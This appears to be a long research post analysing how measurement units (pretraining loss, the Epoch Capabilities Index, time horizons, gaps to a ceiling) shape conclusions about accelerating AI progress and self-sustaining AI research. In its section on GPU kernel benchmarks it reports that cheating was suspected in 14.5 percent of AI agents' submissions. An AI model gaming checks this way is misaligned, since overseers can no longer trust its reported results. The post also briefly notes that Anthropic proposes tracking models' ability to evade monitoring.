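We can repeat METR's before-and-after comparison in other units. We assume the loss was 0.88 at the bend and extend METR's two slopes back three and a quarter years and forward nine months. The percentages in this table are continuous rates.

| Unit | Yearly fall before the bend | Yearly fall after the bend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 |
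| Perplexity (the exponential of loss) | 0.055 | 0.355 | 6.5 |
| Percent of total loss | 2.4% | 19% | 7.9 |
| Percent of reducible loss, if the floor is 0.5 | 5.3% | 49% | 9.2 |

The last ratio also applies to the logarithm of effective compute, whatever the exponent s, because dividing both rates by s doesn't change their ratio. A higher floor makes the acceleration even larger, and with a floor of 0.7 the ratio is about 14.

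Progress accelerated in all of these units. The ratios differ only because each row averages over several years. At the bend, the ratio is 7.1 in every unit. The loss is the same just before and just after the bend, so any smooth conversion to another unit multiplies both speeds by the same number. Changing the unit therefore can't remove a sudden bend, though it can straighten a gradual curve, as taking logarithms straightens an exponential.

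We can't tell from this what caused the bend. With the floor at 0.5 and s at 0.093, effective compute grew only 1.8x a year before the bend, which is less than most estimates for better software alone, and then grew about 50-fold in nine months. The average over the whole four years is an unremarkable 4x or so a year. That pattern fits the explanation that *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls the hypothesis to beat, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, dating research output by when the loss fell puts much of it in the wrong year.

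Anthropic's curve gives this view some support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the two companies test on their own code, so only the slopes can be compared. Even that is difficult, because the same improvement in effective compute can lower the loss by different amounts on different text. It is safer to compare the ratio of each company's later slope to its earlier one.

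### What loss leaves out

Companies measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning.

Two models can even rank in opposite orders by loss and by capability score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 compared with 0.902, yet it scored lower on capability, at 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons come from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI.

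In that reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, it can change with how a company trains its models and formats its tests, and a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic proposes tracking, among other things, overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

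Larsen and colleagues use a deliberately absurd example to show how poorly loss can reflect ability. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

The most serious drawback of using pretraining loss to measure research output is that it leaves out improvements from post-training. Someone who relied on it would conclude that the researchers who turned GPT-4o into o3 had discovered almost nothing.

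### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) includes the effects of reinforcement learning, because it is built from the test scores of finished models. A single test is useful only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

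score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together.

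Under the equation, the odds of a correct answer are e^(α(C − D)), so each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds by e^α. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and the strongest version of GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with an α of 2, that gap multiplies the odds by about 8, enough to raise a score from 20 percent to 67 percent.

Like Elo ratings, the scale has no true zero. The size of its unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The published index uses another scale, on which Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, percentage increases on either scale are meaningless. Going from o3 to GPT-5 is a rise of 2 percent on the published scale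 and nearly 6 percent on the original one.

To relate the index to compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Capability rose roughly linearly with the natural logarithm of training compute, by an average of 0.168 per unit. Doubling effective compute therefore raises capability by about 0.12 on the original scale, much as doubling computing time raises Stockfish's rating by 99 Elo. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about nine doublings of effective compute.

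The best models gained 0.55 a year. Although that is a constant amount, it corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute:

e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 26

By this measure, effective compute grew about 26x a year from larger training runs and better software combined. The figure depends heavily on the conversion, which uses an average of 0.168 across three model families. Separately, the families gave 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, but each value is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Using 0.20 instead of the average gives growth of about 16x a year, and using 0.12 gives about 98x.

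Ho and colleagues found that growth in the index sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 a year, or from about 8x to 60x a year in effective compute. The growth rate nearly doubled on both measures, if growth in effective compute is measured in logarithms. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

Other evidence also suggests that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits.

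The speed-up may also reflect changes at particular companies rather than across the whole field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's frontier followed whichever company was ahead. Anthropic's acceleration might then come from the same advance in reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, a year later.

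### The length of a task

To measure an AI model's *time horizon*, METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the model the same tasks. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the model succeeds on half of the tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon solves about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, although it may finish them much sooner.

Time has a true zero, and researchers usually state progress in doublings, which makes this another proportional unit. METR found that the doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4 in 2024, which would raise yearly growth from 3.3x to 8x. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, dated to October 2024. By early 2026, informal readings of METR's data put growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every three and a half months.

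Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with capability on their original scale:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon is therefore a power of effective compute, with an exponent of 3.69 × 0.168, or about 0.62. Doubling the horizon takes about three times as much effective compute. Returns to research calculated from time horizons would be about 0.62 times as large as those calculated from effective compute, although both units count percentage improvements.

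Errors in the human times also have fairly little effect on the horizon's percentage growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimated the trend with uncertainty about those times included. A systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

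A harder problem is that each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

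This probably does not explain the acceleration in 2024. By the formula above, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, which is inside the easy stretch, and o1, an early reasoning model, had one of about 46 minutes, which is beyond it. If ability had kept improving at a steady pace, the horizon should have doubled more slowly once models left that stretch, but it doubled faster.

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, which take more human time to calibrate. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these abilities is becoming harder.

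### One period in each unit

The table compares GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with o3, released in April 2025. The time horizons come from the formula above, and the conversion from loss again assumes a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.093.

| Measure | GPT-4o to o3 | Sped up in 2024? | Sped up in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.904 to 0.902 | No | Yes, about 7-fold at OpenAI |
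| Effective compute implied by loss | 1.05x | No | Yes |
| ECI, original scale | 1.77 to 2.51 | Yes, nearly 2-fold | No break found |
| Effective compute implied by the ECI | About 80x | Yes | No break found |
| Time horizon | 7 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes | Yes, 1.4- to 1.75-fold | No separate break established |

The ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, when loss hardly moved. In 2026 progress measured by loss sped up, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Loss and the ECI measure the output of different research, so converting them to the same unit can't reconcile them. In effective compute, the same two models are 1.05x apart when measured by loss and 80x apart when measured by the ECI.

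The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. Both test finished models, often on similar skills, and both let models reason at length before answering. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers have suggested this long reasoning as a possible explanation for the disagreement in 2026. Models differ in how well they use the extra output, and improving at this can raise test scores even when loss barely changes.

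The size of the break we should have expected in the ECI depends on how much of its rise came from better pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models with public weights, the ECI at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the frontier does. If better pretraining supplies the other half and suddenly improves seven times as fast, the index should rise nearly four times as fast, which would be hard to miss. But OpenAI's pretraining contributed almost nothing between GPT-4o and o3. If pretraining's share was still only a tenth before the speed-up, the index would rise about 1.6 times as fast, and a few months of noisy scores could easily hide that.

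## Does the choice of unit affect whether AI progress can feed on itself?

In a 1985 example that Ord retells, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, these AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, speed would be infinite. The example leaves out that improvements get harder to find. Recent models include this, usually with the Jones law of motion, to work out whether it outweighs the gain from faster researchers.

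### The usual test

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research input I is proportional to A. Then

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

I = cA

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A exactly when λ is greater than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. (An r of 1 is also where absolute gains per researcher hold steady.)

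Small differences in r around the threshold change the pace of progress only gradually. With λ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 6 percent less time than the one before. With r at 0.8, each takes about 9 percent more. The gap becomes large only after efficiency has risen a thousandfold, when the latest doubling takes 0.6 times as long as the first if r is 1.2 and 2.2 times as long if r is 0.8.

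According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, people usually apply the test by checking whether software improved faster than research input grew while humans did the research. If it did, they expect progress to keep speeding up once AI takes over the work.

Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. This is a different quantity from the returns to research, though both have a threshold of 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns to research are 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

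### How much research does a doubling of efficiency buy?

The line I = cA is an assumption about units. Suppose instead that research input grows as A^k. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(kλ−β), and it rises only if

r > 1/k

Measuring the square of efficiency instead of efficiency itself doubles r and halves k, and other powers rescale them correspondingly. If r is 0.8 and k is 1 for efficiency, then r is 1.6 for its square, and the threshold rises from 1 to 2. Progress fades in both cases because r is below the threshold. Comparing 1.6 with 1 would give the wrong answer, so we can't judge feedback from an estimate of r until we know how research input responds to what r measures.

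For AI, that response is hard to estimate. Most estimates of A measure savings in *training* compute, while the number of AI researchers that a company can employ depends on the compute needed to *run* a model. Suppose a new method reaches the old level of ability with half the parameters and half the training text. Training then takes a quarter as much compute, but running each copy of the model takes about half as much. Training efficiency has quadrupled and the number of AI researchers has only doubled, so k is one half and the threshold for r is 2.

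Developers can also use the saving to build a smarter model, and smarter researchers should count for more. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed together give 4,000 times as much labour, or a k of 0.6. For k to reach 1, the extra capability would have to be worth another factor of 250. It may well be worth that much, but we can't confirm this from a record of past training efficiency.

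Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by measuring mainly the compute needed to run models. In his main source, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Dividing growth rates, as in earlier estimates, would give an r of 1.36 from this figure alone. Because the figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training, which lowers r to 1.07.

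### A product of three elasticities

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, splits k into two parts that someone could in principle measure. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. AI progress accelerates by itself if

returns to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

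From right to left, the elasticities follow the loop. Better efficiency raises capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency again. The two rightmost elasticities multiply to give k, so the condition is still r × k > 1.

The next table starts from invented numbers and then changes one unit at a time.

| Change of unit | Returns to research | Effort to capability | Capability to efficiency | Product |
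|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Report efficiency squared | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Report capability cubed | 1.2 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Report research effort squared | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Each change of unit multiplies one factor and divides an adjacent one by the same number, so mixing factors from different rows gives the wrong product. For example, combining the returns of 2.4 with the other two elasticities from the first row gives 1.8, which makes a loop that is too weak to sustain itself appear nearly twice as strong as it needs to be.

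### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the condition. They set the returns to research at 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been tripling every year. They measured capability as the exponential of the ECI, so one more ECI point multiplies capability by 2.72. A regression of the ECI on the logarithm of training compute gave an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling efficiency does the same.

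The remaining elasticity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

To see whether AI is near that level, they looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from around the start of that period had found no clear benefit to engineers. Later, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

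Other measures of the benefit to workers lead to the same conclusion. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if we counted all of that increase as extra research, it would come to 13 percent per point.

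The returns of 1 are more open to question, and they depend on the unit. That figure uses a threefold yearly saving in the compute needed to predict text equally well. But the elasticity of 6.5 uses the ECI, and on that scale *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a yearly saving of about sixfold. The table keeps the rest of the calibration the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Product at 9 percent per point |
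|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6x | 1.63 | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7.3% | 1.18 |

The loop is close to sustaining itself under the sixfold figure, which matches the ECI better, and already sustains itself under the tenfold figure, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training.

However, the fourfold gain probably overstates the increase in research effort by more than this. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers are too high, and they note that labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly researchers' share of the cost of developing a model in one estimate, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort by about 59 percent. That is 3 percent per ECI point, and the product stays below 0.4 even in the last row. So I would accept their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining,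 but because of this correction rather than the 15 percent threshold.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each of those points would have added 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

They also suggest using spending to estimate how much research effort rises with each ECI point. One point appears to be equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the extra research effort per point. At 30 percent, the loop sustains itself once that share passes about half, but at 15 percent it falls just short even if the company spends its whole budget that way. No AI company publishes the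 share. The 15 to 30 percent estimate is also shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

### What the product leaves open

The product describes the loop at one moment. A forecast also needs the elasticities to stay constant, and they can be constant in one unit while changing in another. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The first halving of that process's compute use cuts the total by 25 percent, from 100 to 75. The fourth cuts it by less than 6 percent, from 56.25 to 53.1. Progress is as fast as ever when measured by the process that AI improves, but it has nearly stopped when measured by total compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

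Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the unit. Under their definition, progress accelerates by itself if the percentage growth rate of A rises as A rises, with human labour and compute held fixed. If research input is proportional to A, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, then r is 0.5. The percentage growth rate falls, which counts as "fizzling out". But A grows with the square of time, as in 1, 4, 9, 16, so each year's absolute gain is larger than the last. In absolute units, progress speeds up whenever β is below 1 + λ, which for this λ means an r above one third.

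Taking logarithms can reverse the conclusion in the other direction. If efficiency goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in equal periods, its growth rate rises sharply each time. Its base-10 logarithm goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. The product of elasticities stays the same when A is squared or cubed, but not when A is replaced by its logarithm.

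Ord points out that one prediction is the same on both scales. If A reaches infinity in a finite time, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Defining an explosion this way makes it depend much less on the unit, but few if any researchers expect a real quantity to reach infinity. Ord also shows that A can't reach infinity in a finite time if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, such as the weeks needed to train a new model. Growth could then be faster than exponential on one scale and not on another, so whether it counts as explosive would again depend on the choice of scale.

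The scale for capability matters for the same reason. With training compute fixed, the percentage growth of capability equals the percentage growth of efficiency times the elasticity of capability to efficiency. If that elasticity falls as software improves, efficiency can accelerate while capability doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term called a *superelasticity* to the condition. It is the percentage change in the elasticity for each 1 percent rise in efficiency, divided by β. Their best guess is close to zero, because the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

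That is true when capability means the exponential of the ECI. Suppose the ECI stands at 150 and each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points. One doubling takes 12 months and the next takes 11.9 months, so efficiency is accelerating, and so is the exponential of the ECI. But the first doubling raises the ECI itself by 3 percent and the next by 2.9 percent, so its percentage growth rate is falling. Percentages of the ECI mean little, but the example shows that whether capability is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, even when everyone agrees on the strength of the feedback loop.

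### Units in other models

Several other models apply a version of the same test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares gains in AI efficiency with the growing number of researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds feedback from the rest of the economy. *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, lets users simulate how AI automation affects the economy.

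| Model | Unit of software progress | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | r is probably above 1, so progress would accelerate |
| Davidson and Houlden | Effective compute, with AI labour proportional to it | r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2; about a 60% chance of acceleration |
| Davidson and colleagues | Computational efficiency of AI that matches human researchers | Growth explodes if the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns |
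| *GATE* | Effective compute, in "effective" arithmetic operations | Depends on the settings the user chooses |
| Tadepalli | Compute needed to run AI on tasks it can do, and the share of tasks it can't | Progress explodes in 49% of simulations |

Forethought averages the efficiency gains from training and running a model. Training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months and running efficiency about every 4, so Eth and Davidson used a doubling time of 6 months for both. According to Tadepalli, their estimates of r range from 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson thought new abilities might matter more than efficiency, but they left out those that can't be expressed as savings in compute, so their unit may understate progress.

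Davidson and Houlden calculate r by multiplying λ/β by the weight of labour in research, as Ho and Whitfill do, because the compute for experiments stays fixed. They also adjust r for AI becoming smarter. If the weight of labour were one third, their r of 1.2 would require a λ/β of 3.6 before that adjustment. Their forecast also depends on the initial speed-up in software progress from full automation, which they expect to be about eightfold. They give a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into one year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

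Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. Each sector can have its own unit, and the condition for explosive growth combines all the elasticities between sectors. Raising any sector's measure to a power changes individual elasticities but not whether growth explodes. In a simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

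The feedback through the economy looks much weaker at present. In the 15 percent calibration, the software loop supplies 0.56 of the required 1. For the economy to supply the rest through training compute alone, each ECI point would have to raise output by about 7 percent. In a recent survey, more than 5,000 executives expected, on average, that AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

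*GATE* measures research input in dollars invested and software progress as growth in effective compute. More effective compute then automates more of the economy's tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. The model represents all algorithmic progress with a single number. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation because the amount of compute saved by better algorithms varies with the size of a training run.

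Tadepalli doubts that a single return can settle the question. In his model, more efficient AI researchers can't sustain an explosion if humans still have to do some essential tasks, and AI that can do more tasks can't sustain one if the number of AI researchers stays fixed. He therefore requires the returns for efficiency and capability to each exceed 1. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 above, and the estimate for capability is 3.45, based on how quickly the share of research that only humans can do is shrinking. He counts equal percentage cuts in that remaining share as equal steps, so going from 50 to 75 percent automated is the same step as going from 90 to 95. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of his simulations.

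The answer can also depend on how research input is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests whether extra cognitive labour can make up for a shortage of compute. In their baseline model it can, so AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their other model accounts for the increasing amount of compute that frontier experiments need. In that model, labour and compute are strong complements, so extra AI researchers achieve little without more chips.

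## What happens to percentage measures near a limit?

Most models of AI improving itself treat β as a constant, so each doubling of efficiency makes further percentage gains harder by the same factor. This can't remain true for a quantity with a *ceiling*, a level it cannot exceed. Near the ceiling, percentage gains shrink because little room for improvement is left, even if researchers are as good at their work as ever.

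### A program at half speed

AI chips run *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A chip has a peak speed, so a kernel running at 50 percent of peak can at most double in speed. Suppose a team of constant size halves the remaining gap to peak speed every year.

| Year | Speed at the start, percent of peak | Speed at the end | Gain | β from this year and the next |
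|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 50% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 75 | 87.5 | 17% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 93.75 | 7% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 96.9 | 3% | |

The last column comes from fitting the Jones law of motion to each pair of neighbouring years. With constant effort, the growth rate under this law is proportional to A^(−β). Speed at the start of year 2 is 1.5 times that at the start of year 1, and the continuous growth rate has fallen by a factor of about 2.6. Since 1.5^2.4 is about 2.6, β is 2.4.

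Someone who saw only the estimates of β would conclude that the research was deteriorating fast, although the team closed half the gap every year. Fitting a single β to the first three years doesn't help, because it gives a value of about 3 and a forecast that the kernel will run at 100 percent of peak a year later and above 105 percent the year after.

We can work out the size of the error in general. Let B be the ceiling, and add a factor to the Jones law that falls to zero as A approaches it:

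(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ × (1 − A/B)

Far below the ceiling, the new factor is close to 1 and nothing changes. (The kernel team is the case where β is 1.) Anyone who leaves the factor out and fits the ordinary law will measure

β + A/(B − A)

instead of β. The extra term is 0.01 when efficiency is at 1 percent of its ceiling, 0.11 at 10 percent, 1 at 50 percent and 9 at 90 percent.

The returns to research, r, fall as efficiency approaches the ceiling. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is 1.25 when efficiency is far below the ceiling, drops below 1 once efficiency passes a sixth of the ceiling, and is 0.56 at the halfway point. The lower value is the right one for judging whether progress can speed up at that point. But it is not a lasting measure of how hard ideas are to find, and the earlier 1.25 does not hold all the way to the ceiling.

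### Counting the gap instead

We could instead count equal percentage cuts in the *remaining gap* as equal amounts of output, so that output is the fall in the logarithm of B − A. In this unit, the kernel team's output was constant at one halving of the gap per year. The unit suits the search model with a bounded tail, where each new record closes, on average, a fixed share of the gap. Counting percentage falls in reducible loss is a similar approach.

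We can count halvings of the gap only if we know where the ceiling is, which is a drawback. The next table shows the count for the same speeds, from 50 to 93.75, under three different assumptions about the ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.58 |
| 100 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Steady output appears to more than double in two years if the ceiling is set 5 percent too low, and to fall by 40 percent if it is set 10 percent too high.

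The result also depends on whether we measure the gap in speed or in running time. If the minimum time for a task is 1 second and the first year's work cuts the time from 2 seconds to 1.33, the gap in speed halves but the excess time falls to a third. In the third year, the excess time falls by a factor of 2.1, so the two measures nearly agree near the limit.

Engineers at NVIDIA score kernels by excess time. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest possible running time for each on NVIDIA's B200 chip. This is either the time needed to do the arithmetic at peak speed or the time needed to move the data at peak bandwidth, whichever is longer. They then defined

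score = G₀ ÷ (G₀ + G)

where G is the kernel's excess over the minimum time and G₀ is the excess of a baseline program. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. Repeatedly halving the excess takes the score from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, so equal steps in the score are not equal steps in the gap. But score ÷ (1 − score) equals G₀/G, so the logarithm of that ratio is exactly the gap unit.

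In tests by Lin and colleagues, AI agents reached a median score of 0.732 on the problems, which leaves about 37 percent of the baseline's excess time. Speedup was a poor guide to the distance left to the limit, with a correlation of only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A kernel could be ten times faster than the reference code and still more than ten times slower than the limit. A percentage unit counts all of such a speedup, even if most of it came from starting with a bad program.

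The limits are estimates. Lin and colleagues calculate them from the shape of the data, not its values, so a kernel that exploits repeated values might beat its limit. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) adds that a limit calculated for 32-bit numbers doesn't apply to a kernel that uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster. When a kernel beats its limit, Lin and colleagues recheck the limit and look for cheating, which they suspected in 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions.

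Some kernels are close to a limit. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a faster program for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to the others. For one type of attention, it was 13 percent faster than a program that experts had already tuned heavily. Profiling showed that the chip's matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Removing the remaining idle time would add less than 4 percent, unless someone also finds a way to do less arithmetic.

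### When one part holds back the rest

A ceiling can also come from a part of the job that nobody is improving. If a job has two steps, one after the other, their costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole job, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. If the steps cost the same at first, reducing one step's cost to zero only doubles A. In general, a 1 percent increase in A₁ increases A by 1 percent times the first step's share of the total cost.

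That share shrinks as the step improves. Rearranging the equation shows that it equals 1 − A/A₂, the earlier ceiling factor with A₂ as the ceiling, so a bottleneck distorts β in the same way as a physical limit. Growth spurts like the earlier one with two training processes end for this reason, and total efficiency follows an S-shaped curve.

Speeding up one step can help even less when steps run at the same time, because the job takes as long as the slowest step. In the model of attention that Stashuk and colleagues start from, the matrix arithmetic for one block of data takes 2,048 cycles, the exponentials also take 2,048, and memory traffic takes 1,536. If all three overlap perfectly, doubling the speed of the matrix units alone saves no time, because the exponentials still take 2,048 cycles.

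Measurements on real chips show the same problem. NVIDIA's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, but *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that the whole attention loop did not speed up by that much. On inputs of 32,768 tokens, the B300 performed 2,945 trillion operations a second and the GB200 2,998 trillion. The B300 had slightly fewer processors and a lower maximum clock speed, which probably explains its small deficit but not the lack of a 50 percent speedup.

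### A ceiling that mathematicians can prove

The limit is now known for one central operation, matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n^3 multiplications. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) recounts that Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and that researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the computer-checked proof, which passed two separate proof checkers.

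The value of this progress in percentage terms depends on the size of the matrices. The table ignores constant factors.

| n | Saving from lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 | Further saving if the limit had been 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7x | 3.2x |
| 10,000 | 3.0x | 10x |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3x | 32x |

The October result closed the entire gap between the exponent and its limit. Many researchers had expected the limit to be 2, in which case the result would have closed about a third of the gap. Because the gap unit counts closing the whole gap as infinitely many halvings, it fails as a measure when researchers can reach the limit exactly.

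The November paper also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that bound is 500 million, compared with a trillion by the ordinary method, so no algorithm can reduce the count more than 2,000-fold.

Engineers can't expect to get most of that saving in practice. Maier writes that the result won't change practical computing, because the exponent describes only how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's October argument yields "no competitive finite matrix size". In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) has since constructed an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as desired, but such an algorithm can still be slower than the ordinary one at every size people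 use.

### Limits that nobody can locate

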